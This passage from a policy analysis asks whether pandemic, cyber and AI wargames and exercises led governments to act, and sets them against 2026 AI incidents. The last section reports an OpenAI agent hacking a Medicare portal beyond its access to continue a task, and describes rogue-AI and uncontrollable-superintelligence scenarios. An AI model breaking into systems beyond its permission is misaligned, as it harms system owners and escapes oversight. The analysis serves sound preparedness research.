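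| Proud Prophet, 1983 | Nobody can tell | Bracken says so, but no public document confirms it |
| Contact Energy's role-play | Yes, according to one manager | No, the executives ignored it |

Wargame designers make a related distinction between validity and utility. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) calls a game valid if its objectives are suited to gaming, the players follow the design, and the report is honest and complete. A game has utility if the sponsor accepts it and people act on it in a way that visibly affects national security. Utility can be negative if people act on a misleading game. Validity in this sense depends on how well organisers run a game, so a valid game can still lead to wrong conclusions.

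Evidence that officials heeded a game also has to distinguish a changed mind from a changed decision. Ball changed his mind and wrote to Rusk, yet the bombing began. An organisation that reports how many ministers attended its AI exercise, or how many found it valuable, has not shown that the exercise changed anyone's mind, let alone a decision.

Downes-Martin and colleagues advise having the sponsor and the most important officials play Red, and never Blue or the umpires. SIGMA II went against this advice in September 1964, when Bundy, LeMay and Wheeler all played Blue. The strategy that failed was therefore their own, and each had a reason to blame the game. An AI exercise could follow the advice by having a minister who favours voluntary agreements with developers play a developer's chief executive and find out how easy the agreements are to get around.

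## Pandemic exercises before COVID-19

The SIGMA games were mostly right about bombing, but officials bombed anyway. Pandemic exercises show more closely how a government fails to act on an exercise, because the organisers listed each recommendation and a real pandemic soon followed. Britain ran Exercise Alice and Exercise Cygnus in 2016, the United States ran Crimson Contagion in 2019, and COVID-19 reached both countries in January 2020.

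| Exercise | Outbreak in the scenario | Scale | Stage of the outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, February 2016 | Travellers bring MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus, to England from Saudi Arabia | 32 participants, one day | From 3 patients to 50 confirmed cases and 650 possible contacts |
| Cygnus, October 2016 | A new influenza, "swan flu", affects up to half the UK population and causes 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths | About 957 people, three days | Week seven, near the peak |
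| Crimson Contagion, January to August 2019 | H7N9 influenza spreads from China and is expected to make 110 million Americans ill | Federal agencies, 12 states, hospitals and companies | The first weeks of a pandemic |

All three used real government bodies in their real roles and invented only the outbreak, so invented names can't explain what went wrong.

### What the exercises found

*The report on Exercise Alice* (Public Health England, 2016) describes a tabletop exercise for the Department of Health, NHS England and Public Health England, then the agency responsible for disease control. Davies (2016), England's chief medical officer, wrote in the invitation that a MERS outbreak in South Korea had prompted the exercise. Participants agreed that front-line staff needed enough protective equipment and clearer instructions for using it. They noted that there was "no systematic way of doing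 the sampling" outside hospitals. The most controversial question, which they did not settle, was whether to force people who had been exposed into quarantine or ask them to isolate at home. The 12 resulting actions included a plan for community sampling, a live database of contacts, and a briefing paper on South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people.

The scenario involved real mosques in London and the Birmingham area. Participants discussed cultural sensitivities within their own organisations but not with the whole group. The use of real places may have made them reluctant to speak openly, a problem invented names are meant to reduce, though the group may also have run out of time.

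Cygnus participants worked from their usual offices and reported to four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee. Ministers attended two of the meetings. Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020), completed in 2017, concluded that the country's preparedness was "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". It made 22 detailed recommendations under four headings: write a single account of how the whole government would respond, prepare emergency legislation, find out how the public would react, and plan how to expand services quickly.

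The most accurate warning was about social care. The NHS planned to free beds by moving patients into care homes, but local officials doubted that the homes could take them. Nobody could work out how many places there were, because private companies owned many of the homes. In spring 2020 English hospitals discharged thousands of patients to care homes, many without testing them for the virus. In October 2026 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that poor planning in local government had contributed to the pandemic's devastating impact on adult social care (Ford, 2026, *Local government pandemic planning criticised by Covid Inquiry*).

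The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran Crimson Contagion, a series of four events (City of Chicago, 2019) that ended with a four-day exercise in August 2019. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Key Findings* (2020) concluded that the federal government had too little money set aside for a severe influenza pandemic and that its plans did not explain how the government would be organised when HHS was in charge. Both findings held up within weeks of COVID-19 spreading in the United States. In March 2020 Congress passed an $8.3 billion emergency package, and the White House moved control of the response from HHS to the Federal Emergency Management Agency.

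### What governments carried out

HuffPost, summarising a New York Times investigation, reported that the Trump administration did little to act on the lessons of Crimson Contagion. That criticism is somewhat harsh because the administration had little time. HHS's draft report was dated October 2019, and its *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) was dated January 2020. No government could have reorganised itself and built up its supplies in that time, although officials could have settled who was in charge.

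Britain had more than three years to carry out the Alice report's 12 actions before COVID-19. The report ends with a table of the actions, but the column headed "Action allocation" is empty. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024), the Department of Health, which had commissioned Alice, was supposed to assign the actions and never did. Its most senior official told the Inquiry that it had pursued some of them "partially". Nobody finished the briefing paper on South Korea or the plan comparing quarantine with self-isolation.

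Public Health England (PHE) did better with the actions it was responsible for. It developed a blood test procedure and guidance on contacts, and used its new protocols when a traveller brought MERS to England in August 2018. But four of the 12 actions, including an instructional video on protective equipment and a protocol for fast clinical trials, were "not within PHE's remit", according to *Freedom of Information requests* (2022), a letter from PHE's successor, the UK Health Security Agency. A minister told the UK Parliament that health ministers first received the Alice report in December 2020, after somebody had requested it under freedom of information law.

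Whether the UK government carried out the recommendations of Exercise Cygnus depends on whether unfinished work counts. The government accepted all 22, and the Department of Health and Social Care's *About Exercise Cygnus* (2020) states that actions on every one "have been taken forward". The BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic* reports that the government had completed eight by June 2020. One success was a draft Pandemic Influenza Bill, which officials adapted into emergency coronavirus legislation in 2020, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 20th October 2020* (2020). Much of the other work stalled when the government moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

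Peters reported evidence to the Inquiry that the government kept Cygnus's lessons from local councils, which would have had to carry out much of the social care work.

### Ignored lessons or the wrong disease

One explanation for Britain's poor preparation is that the exercises reached the right conclusions but officials did not act on them. The strongest evidence is that the same findings kept recurring. In June 2003, after the first British case of SARS, another coronavirus disease, Exercise Shipshape identified a need for contact tracing, protective equipment, spare hospital capacity, clearer departmental roles and a strategy for care homes. Thirteen years later, Exercises Alice and Cygnus identified most of the same needs. The Inquiry concluded that Britain would have been better prepared for COVID-19 if it had heeded the lessons of SARS and the exercises that followed.

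The rival explanation is that planning for influenza fixed attention on the wrong disease and the wrong response. The government's only UK-wide pandemic strategy, from 2011, was written for influenza, though it was meant to be adaptable. Cygnus was not designed to consider other diseases or ways to prevent widespread transmission. It started in week seven, when the fictional government had already ordered a vaccine, arranged supplies of protective equipment, and stopped giving preventive drugs to patients' households. Players therefore had no reason to ask whether anyone could have stopped the virus earlier, or what they would do if the equipment didn't arrive.

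The 22 recommendations don't include mass testing, contact tracing or border controls. If officials had carried out all of them, Britain would have had better plans for care homes, hospital triage and burying the dead, but no more capacity to find cases. In March 2020 it stopped community testing as the virus was starting to spread rapidly.

But Britain had also run a coronavirus exercise, Alice, eight months before Cygnus, and its participants had asked about sampling, contact data and quarantine. The government therefore can't blame its choice of disease alone for gaps in its preparation for COVID-19. Alice involved a much smaller outbreak than Cygnus, and a plan to trace 650 contacts might have been useless against thousands of new cases a day. No British exercise combined Alice's disease with Cygnus's scale.

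South Korea's experience suggests that a small outbreak can still teach a country to prepare for a larger one. After MERS, it built spare isolation beds and a network of public and private laboratories that could quickly expand testing, and it identified and isolated COVID-19 cases early. Taiwan did something similar after SARS. Both had learned from real outbreaks, which may persuade governments to spend money when a one-day exercise does not. The Inquiry also found that East Asian governments thought the right infrastructure could halt a virus, while British plans were mostly about coping with one. Britain's health department admitted in September 2020 that understanding the Asian response sooner might have helped it start building testing systems earlier. Exercise Alice's briefing paper, which was never written, was meant to provide that understanding.

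Ignored lessons explain much of the failure in social care and quarantine, and the influenza scenario explains much of the failure to plan for mass testing. The two problems also reinforced each other, because officials with an influenza strategy had little reason to finish a list of actions about MERS.

| Conclusion | Where it arose | How it fared in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff need enough protective equipment, and someone must decide who gets it | Shipshape, Alice, and Cygnet, a rehearsal for Cygnus | General: health and care staff faced shortages |
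| Sampling and laboratory work must expand quickly | Alice | General: Britain could not test enough people |
| It is unclear who is in charge or who reports to whom | Shipshape, Cygnus, Crimson Contagion | General: the United States changed the lead agency in mid-crisis |
| Care homes may not be able to take hospital patients | Cygnus | General to any pandemic that fills hospitals |
| Improve the distribution of antiviral drugs | Cygnus | Tied to influenza: the stockpiled drugs did not treat COVID-19 |
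| Plan mainly for the peak | Assumed by Cygnus | Tied to the scenario: the early weeks mattered most |

The general conclusions are about people, supplies and authority, which any fast-spreading disease strains. The narrower ones depend on a drug or a starting date that the designers chose. Organisers could sort conclusions this way on the day of an exercise by asking which would still hold if the disease spread differently or the scenario began a month earlier.

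### Why some recommendations were carried out

The reports made it easy to do nothing. Only eight of Cygnus's 22 recommendations name the organisations that should act, and only three of those give a single body the lead. The recommendation on managing excess deaths names seven departments. None of the recommendations has a deadline or a budget. In both reports, Public Health England only suggested that the "appropriate organisations" review the lessons and decide whether to act.

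Ownership seems to have mattered most. Public Health England did much of the Alice work within its own powers, while actions that depended on another body made no progress or have no recorded result. But the completed actions were also easier. A few officials can write a test procedure, a set of answers to common questions or a draft bill. Surge capacity in social care needs money, buildings, staff and the consent of private companies, and would have been hard to achieve even with one minister in charge. The evidence can't fully separate the effect of ownership from the effect of difficulty.

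An exercise in March 2015 tested how hospitals would handle several Ebola patients at once and found serious problems. Soon afterwards the health service created and funded a programme for dangerous infectious diseases, which commissioned four new treatment centres for airborne infections, with two beds each. The Inquiry counted the programme as a success for small outbreaks. But the eight beds would have held fewer than a sixth of the 50 patients in Exercise Alice, so a funded recommendation can still be too small for the problem. Continuing costs particularly hinder recommendations such as better disease surveillance, the top priority of players in RAND's Viral Uplift scenario, because governments have to pay for staff and laboratories even in years without outbreaks.

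After Cygnus, the government planned to update its response plans by 2018 but missed the deadline. Nobody outside government could complain, because the report wasn't public.

Publication is the least tested of these conditions, since neither British report came out until after the pandemic had begun. Earlier publication would at least have informed councils of the social care problem and let journalists and members of parliament ask who was responsible for the empty column in Alice's table. All 21 people who returned feedback forms agreed that Alice had highlighted important areas for development, but their enthusiasm gave the organisers no indication of what would follow.

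### The government's reply and Exercise Pegasus

In July 2024, the Inquiry made ten recommendations, including that the UK's governments stop relying on single worst-case scenarios and hold a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. It also recommended that every civil emergency exercise be followed by a published report within three months and an action plan naming who would do what within six months. The government replied in January 2025, and UK Government (2025) gave progress updates that June. The Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) links to a public dashboard that tracks action on the Inquiry's recommendations.

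The first new exercise was Pegasus, in autumn 2025. Ministers called it the largest simulation of a pandemic in UK history, with every department taking part, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 16th September 2025* (2025). Its design corrected two faults in Cygnus by using a new enterovirus instead of influenza and by starting when the virus emerged. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. The emergence phase began on 18 September, followed by containment on 9 October and mitigation on 30 October. A fourth phase, on recovery, was planned for summer 2026.

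The virus came from a fictional island, so no real country was blamed for it. The invented origin probably made the exercise little less realistic for hospitals and councils, but it may have made border decisions easier, since no minister had to close a route to a real trading partner. The government says the lessons will apply to other diseases and modes of transmission (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 4th November 2025*, 2025). That is plausible for testing, supplies and lines of authority, but less so for hospital care, because a virus that paralyses people requires different treatment from one that damages their lungs.

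Pegasus has had more visible results than Cygnus had at the same stage. UK Government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, published in March 2026, draws on early findings from Pegasus and replaces the 2011 influenza strategy. It came with £1 billion for health protection, including larger stockpiles of testing materials, according to UK Government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published*. However, the Inquiry's findings supported similar measures, so ministers might have done much of this without an exercise.

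The full report is due in winter 2026 and did not seem to have appeared by early December, more than a year after the third phase. Ministers can fairly reply that the exercise did not end until the recovery phase. But the delay makes it hard for outsiders to tell which of the strategy's commitments came from Pegasus, or to check whether someone is responsible for acting on each lesson.

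## Cyber exercises that led to new institutions or guidance

Two sets of American cyber exercises had clearer results than Britain's Exercise Alice, whose follow-up actions the health department never assigned. After the 1997 exercise Eligible Receiver, the Pentagon created its first joint force for defending its computer networks. After two AI exercises in 2024, CISA published guidance on sharing information about AI security incidents. The results of a Canadian AI workshop in 2025 are much less clear.

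### Breaking into the Pentagon

The Pentagon ran Eligible Receiver from 9 to 13 June 1997. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's briefing slides, *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, describe it as the first large-scale test of the military's ability to respond to an attack on its information infrastructure. A red team from the National Security Agency (NSA) played the attackers. According to *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018), a history based on declassified documents, the team posed as North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces trying to make Washington change its policies towards those countries.

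The exercise combined simulated attacks with actual ones. Security Magazine reports that attacks on the power grids and emergency phone lines of eight American cities were simulated in a tabletop game. But the red team actually broke into the computers of Pacific Command, which commanded American forces in the Pacific. Role-players also staged the hijacking of a ship at sea.

The red team used ordinary equipment and freely available software. SC Magazine, summarising a book by the journalist Fred Kaplan, reports that the team got into the National Military Command Center on the first day and that many systems had very simple passwords or none. Keith Abernethy, who chose the red team's targets, later said that the defenders were on the run by the third day and that his team had used only about 30% of what it had.

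The defenders also had trouble working out who should respond. Major General Byron of the Marine Corps noted that it was difficult to tell an ordinary crime from an attack directed by an enemy, and therefore to decide whether law enforcement or the military should act.

Martelle writes that the results shocked decision-makers. One senior defence official, quoted in the National Security Archive's *New documents demonstrate the multi-agency impact of Eligible Receiver 97-1 (ER97-1)*, called ER97-1 the most "interesting, informative, and challenging exercise" in a long time. The Department of Defense's *Eligible Receiver 97-1* slides list the next steps, including a detailed technical review and using red teams in other exercises to check that the fixes worked. Few organisers of the exercises described so far planned to test their own remedies.

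### A real intrusion

In February 1998 intruders broke into unclassified military computers while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, and some officials suspected the Iraqi government. The intruders were two Californian teenagers and an Israeli hacker who had been advising them. The government called the case Solar Sunrise. Martelle says that both the exercise and the intrusion indicated that the small Joint Staff cell responsible for cyber incidents could not handle a fast-moving crisis.

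In December 1998 the Pentagon set up the Joint Task Force–Computer Network Defense, which reported directly to the deputy secretary of defence. Its first commander was John Campbell, the general whose office had run the old cell. After several reorganisations it became part of US Cyber Command, which has ranked equally with the military's other top commands since 2018.

Martelle credits the exercise with leading "directly" to this force, but judging by the dates, the Solar Sunrise intrusion also seems to deserve some credit. The Pentagon was still relying on the old cell eight months after Eligible Receiver, and it had the new force ten months after Solar Sunrise. It may have been planning the force before the intrusion, since large organisations take a long time to create a command. I think the exercise probably revealed the problem and the teenagers' intrusion made it hard to delay a response,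 though we can't test this.

The exercise's diagnosis of the weaknesses transferred to real events, although its story about the attackers did not. It imagined hostile states, but the next well-known intruders were teenagers, and officials faced the question Byron had raised about crime and war.

Some people who have promoted the exercise's reputation have a stake in it. Campbell, Abernethy and Michael Sare, the head of the red team, all pushed for the release of the records. But the declassified slides record significant vulnerabilities and a deficient response, and the task force's founding date is known. The evidence is therefore much firmer than it is for the claim that Proud Prophet changed nuclear strategy.

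### CISA's AI exercises

On 13 June 2024 CISA held what it called the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), which works with companies on cyber threats, organised the exercise. More than 50 experts met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. CISA listed OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Palantir among the participants, along with the FBI, the NSA and the Department of Defense. The cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand sent observers, according to CyberScoop's *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity*.

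CISA said little about the plot at the time, but its page for the *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* now lists the first scenario as a resource. In three modules about an attack involving an AI-enabled system, participants discussed what counts as an AI incident, what information to share, and how companies and the government should work together. The attack was fictional, but the companies and agencies took part as themselves, so nobody had to guess how an invented developer would behave.

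The most practical gap was that people didn't know whom to call. Clayton Romans, a JCDC official, told Axios (*Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024) that the exercise helped CISA and the companies work out the right contacts at each other's organizations. Romans also wanted to establish a common vocabulary, because some of the AI companies had never worked with the JCDC.

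Lucas, a participant, argues in *Thoughts*, a blog post about the exercise, that "information sharing" is too broad a goal because a group like this one contains competitors, customers and suppliers, who have different reasons to keep quiet. Lucas suspects that companies already had ways to share information and held back because the risks seemed to outweigh the benefits. Lucas also doubts that AI incidents differ much from other security incidents. The post still warmly praises the event.

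### From the exercises to the playbook

CISA ran a second exercise later in 2024, hosted by Scale AI, to refine a draft of its guidance. This time it included companies that use AI to run critical infrastructure. CISA published the guidance, the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, in January 2025, days before President Biden left office. It describes how companies can voluntarily share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and what CISA may do with that information. About 150 specialists took part in the two exercises, and CISA says their insights shaped the playbook.

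The exercises and the playbook are clearly connected, because CISA announced them together. The day after the first exercise, it said the playbook would appear by the end of the year, so the decision to write one didn't come from anything the players discovered. The exercises could still have improved the contents, and Cisco, one of the participating companies, says the second one did. But CISA doesn't seem to have published the earlier drafts, so outsiders can't see what changed.

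The playbook also does little to solve the problem Lucas identified, because clearer reporting instructions are of little use to a company that fears the consequences of reporting. An opinion article in CyberScoop praises the playbook but says its success depends on trust, including rigorous use of the legal protections for companies that share information. It says that after the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a fuel supplier, many companies worried that telling federal agencies about incidents would expose them to regulators.

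### What became of the playbook and the JCDC

There seems to be no public account of anyone using the playbook in a real incident. This is only weak evidence that nobody has used it, because companies usually share such information in confidence. There also seems to be no updated edition, although CISA had promised regular updates.

The loss of people who were supposed to run it is better documented. In July 2025 a contract with the consultancy ICF expired, and the number of ICF contractors at the JCDC fell from more than 100 to 10, according to an unnamed source quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. The unit has few federal employees, and the contractors had helped manage its relations with other agencies. CISA said it was taking steps to avoid any effect on its work. By May 2026 CISA as a whole had lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber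 agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), though it was planning to hire more than 300 people.

The exercise's clearest benefit was that participants learned whom to contact, but this benefit lasts only while those people stay in their jobs. A contact list from 2024 may now be of little use. Organisers who count new relationships as an outcome should check a year later whether they still exist.

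The Trump administration still aims to share information about AI threats but is looking for a new way to do it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told three government bodies to establish an information-sharing centre for AI security, Cybersecurity Dive reports. In February 2026 the centre was still under "ongoing policy dialogue", according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). In July the Department of Homeland Security introduced ANCHOR-CI, which succeeds the arrangements with infrastructure companies that the administration scrapped in 2025. A former CISA official told CyberScoop it was an open question whether the new system would be better.

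CISA's role in AI policy has also shrunk. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that the White House has left the agency out of public discussions of the task force, which is new. Experts told Geller that without CISA, the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators, something the 2024 exercises were meant to make easier.

### Five futures in Ottawa

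On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop on AI and national security. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and people from the industry attended under the Chatham House Rule, which bars attributing remarks to participants. The organisers' report, *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026), describes the workshop.

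Participants considered five scenarios for the world in 2030 instead of responding to one unfolding crisis, so the workshop was closer to a seminar than to a tabletop exercise. The organisers built the scenarios from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, how well people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier.

| Scenario | State of AI in 2030 |
|---|---|
| AI Stall | About as capable as today and easier to control |
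| Precarious Precipice | Advanced, short of AGI and mostly controllable, in a world with systemic weaknesses |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences |
| Hyperpower | A single controllable superintelligence |
| Rogue ASI | One or more superintelligences that nobody can control |

The main finding is that governments must prepare for the full range of futures, including human-level or superhuman AI within five years. This conclusion follows closely from the choice of scenarios, because Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose them partly to draw attention to neglected risks. They present their findings as preliminary and say their key messages draw on the background literature as well as the discussion, so it is hard to tell how much the officials contributed.

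I could find no Canadian law, strategy or budget that credits the workshop. The closest link I found in government is Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2026), a set of four AI scenarios from the federal foresight unit, whose staff had led two of the workshop's discussion groups. But writing scenarios is that unit's job, and nothing in the publication indicates that the workshop prompted these. In August 2026 an essay for the Network for Strategic Analysis cited the workshop as evidence that superhuman AI is a serious policy concern. It also noted that more than thirty members of parliament and senators had called superintelligence a national security priority, but did not say that the workshop had influenced them.

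Before the workshop, the Privy Council Office's intelligence assessment staff had already warned of unexpected leaps in AI capability and "moments of strategic surprise" in the office's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Inventory* (2023). The workshop may have spread that concern to other departments or influenced confidential advice to ministers. The workshop is also recent, and its report has been public for less than a year.

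### Realism or ownership?

Eligible Receiver had the largest effect and was the only one of these exercises to attack real systems. That suggests realism matters, but the Pentagon also controlled both the networks it attacked and the organisation it later changed, which may also explain the effect.

| Exercise | What was real | What the organiser could change | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible Receiver: military networks | The networks and the break-ins | Its own networks and command structure | A joint defence force, after a real intrusion |
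| Eligible Receiver: power and emergency lines | No attack took place | Very little, since others ran them | Officials briefed a presidential commission on infrastructure |
| CISA's AI exercises | The participating companies and agencies | Its own guidance, but not what companies choose to share | A voluntary playbook |
| The Ottawa workshop | The participants; the futures were invented | Advice to the Canadian government | Citations, but no known policy |

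CISA's playbook shows that an exercise can lead to a policy document without being realistic. The agency ran the exercises, wrote the playbook and needed nobody's permission to publish it. The Ottawa organisers recommended, among other things, that no one develop superintelligence until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable, which Canada can't bring about alone, however realistic the workshop.

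Ownership alone isn't enough, as the unassigned actions from Exercise Alice showed. It worked for CISA partly because a voluntary guide takes little effort to produce and the agency already wanted one. Reorganising the Pentagon was harder, and I think realism helped there by making the results difficult to dispute. General LeMay could say that umpires had rigged a Vietnam game against air power, but an officer whose command centre the NSA had entered on the first day could not dismiss the result that way.

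An organiser often needs to own the systems being tested to make an exercise realistic. In Eligible Receiver, the NSA could break into Pacific Command's computers because the Pentagon allowed it to. In AI, companies own the most advanced systems and governments make the rules, so neither can easily run a similar exercise alone. A ministry that wants to test whether a developer could shut down a rogue agent needs the developer's permission.

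Governments could still test their own actual response to an invented AI incident, much as Eligible Receiver attributed real break-ins to fictional enemies. CISA could, for example, make an unannounced call to the emergency contact at each company that took part in 2024, ask for the information the playbook describes, and record how long it takes to arrive.

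## AI incidents of 2026 set beside the exercises

Australia's government faced something like that unannounced test in September 2026, when OpenAI emailed an Australian agency about a break-in by an AI agent. This was one of four events in 2026 that resemble situations from AI exercises. Real events can partly check an exercise's conclusions, but only if the exercise came first.

| Event in 2026 | Exercise to compare | Date of the exercise |
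|---|---|---|
| April: Anthropic restricts access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability | RAND's Cyber Surprise | Scenario existed by October 2025; report published March 2026 |
| June: an OpenAI agent breaks into an Australian Medicare portal | CISA's first AI exercise; RAND's European sessions | June 2024; report published 1 July 2026 |
| September: the United States and China agree on a channel for AI incidents | RAND's Robot Insurgency | Four runs from spring 2025; report published October 2025 |
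| November: Britain reports a rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks | RAND's European sessions | Report published 1 July 2026 |

### An email to a public inbox

The officials in RAND's European sessions concluded that governments would depend on whatever an AI developer chose to tell them. RAND published this finding 12 days after the Medicare break-in and ten weeks before OpenAI reported the break-in, so the officials can't have known about it.

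Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health body, then hacked into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare public health insurance. The agent reached both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or deleted data.

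OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, after reviewing "billions" of past runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email a day and a half later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the break-in and another 29 to report it.

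The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). He also described the hack in a speech to the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the case strengthened its plans for an AI safety law in 2027.

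The European finding held up well, since the Australian government knew nothing until the developer wrote to it. But the fictional government had funded its developer and was embarrassed to act against it, whereas Albanese could criticise a foreign company in public with little political risk. The fictional government's position may still resemble that of France or Germany.

The exercises missed the delay inside government. In a Day After exercise, an expert briefs the cabinet as soon as play begins, so a warning can't sit unread in an inbox. Robot Insurgency players worried about identifying an attacker, but in Australia OpenAI identified its own agent, so noticing the attack was the harder problem.

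CISA's 2024 exercise came closer, because its participants found that they didn't know whom to call. OpenAI took part and Australia's cyber agency sent observers, so this is the nearest thing to a case of participants later handling a real incident. Two years later, OpenAI used a public tip-off address at a different agency. That is a normal way to report a software flaw, and the people involved may have been entirely different. Still, any contacts the two organisations made in 2024 did not get the news to the prime minister's office quickly.

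### The wrong country in front

In Cyber Surprise, China gains the decisive cyber model first. Girven listed the scenario in October 2025 among those RAND had yet to report on, so its designers wrote it at least five months before Mythos Preview. That leap came in April 2026 from Anthropic, an American company.

Anthropic said it restricted the model because of its hacking ability, and gave selected organisations access so they could secure their software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

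The country that has the model matters because it changes who makes the first decision. If China has it, Washington has to find out what it can do and deter its use. When Anthropic had it, the urgent question was who should get access, and the company decided that itself. An exercise about a Chinese breakthrough gives officials little practice in dealing with an American company that has already decided who gets access.

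The miss is less serious if China catches up quickly. Defense One (2026) reports that Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, put China "three to five months behind" after extensive briefings that covered Mythos. Restricting one company's model also has limited effect if other models can do similar things. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that publicly available models could already carry out complex hacking tasks.

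The designers also chose China's lead as a premise, so it wasn't the players' mistake. A government can reasonably rehearse the version it fears most, but it should check which lessons depend on who is ahead. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025), another RAND report, recommended more AI expertise and access for the government and stronger critical infrastructure, both of which would be useful whichever country led.

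### Familiar attacks at greater speed

In the European scenario, criminals used a powerful model for cyberattacks, and then a rival open-weight model appeared that nobody could easily control. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, describes attackers combining hacking software made for authorised security tests with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to companies' models.

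The scenario's second turn was therefore right that open models would make misuse hard to stop. The first turn fits less well, because the fictional government faced one harmful model from one developer. The NCSC named six attack tools, so a minister would have no single company to confront.

The real attacks were also less exotic than those in the exercises. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses was new and that ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all of what it had seen. The European players had asked for a baseline review of how exposed national systems were, which suits this problem. By contrast, some players in every run of Robot Insurgency argued that defending against AI attacks would probably require AI defences. David Chismon of the NCSC has warned that ideas for autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

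A US Army exercise used a more dramatic version of the threat. Breaking Defense describes its scenario as a 2027 crisis in the Indo-Pacific in which an adversary's AI attacked in repeated waves and adapted arguably faster than human defenders could. Executives from 14 technology companies took part. The NCSC found that the new tools worked faster than people and learned instantly from failure, but were noisy and easy to detect, at least for now.

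These judgements may not last. On 3 November, British officials said they had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in known software flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the NCSC reported the marked rise. In early December it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026), on how progress in the most advanced models changes the risk for every organisation.

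### A line to Beijing

Players in all four runs of Robot Insurgency wanted a back channel to China for dealing with a rogue AI agent, set up beforehand so that both sides would already be familiar with the threat. Smith and colleagues published this finding on 22 October 2025.

Eleven months later, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as announcing a channel for "SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence", while China's State Council refers to "AI incidents".

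This is the closest match of the four, but there are good reasons not to credit the exercise. Rival powers have used hotlines since the Cold War, so players asked about a global emergency would naturally think of one. ChinaTechNews reports that the announcement followed weeks of calls from prominent figures for stricter AI regulation. By then OpenAI's agents had also caused real incidents. Two Moonshots players had disagreed about how far to cooperate with Beijing, so RAND's exercises as a whole didn't support a single conclusion.

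The channel may also fall short of what the players wanted. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that American officials announced plans for the channel before the presidents met, and that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. In their title, they call for "a habit of talking", which takes longer to establish than a channel.

Someone who played Robot Insurgency could have carried the idea into government. The players included current officials from the departments of State, Commerce and War and from the intelligence community. But RAND doesn't name them, so outsiders can't check whether any worked on the agreement.

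The rest of Robot Insurgency has not happened. RAND set the story in late 2025 and early 2026, but no AI incident of 2026 came close to its 26 deaths. The players in the exercise wanted a psychological analysis of the rogue agents. The OpenAI agent in the Medicare case broke into a computer to continue an ordinary task. Players in an exercise about that kind of agent would spend less time on its intentions and more on what the company had allowed it to do.

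### Exercises that follow the news

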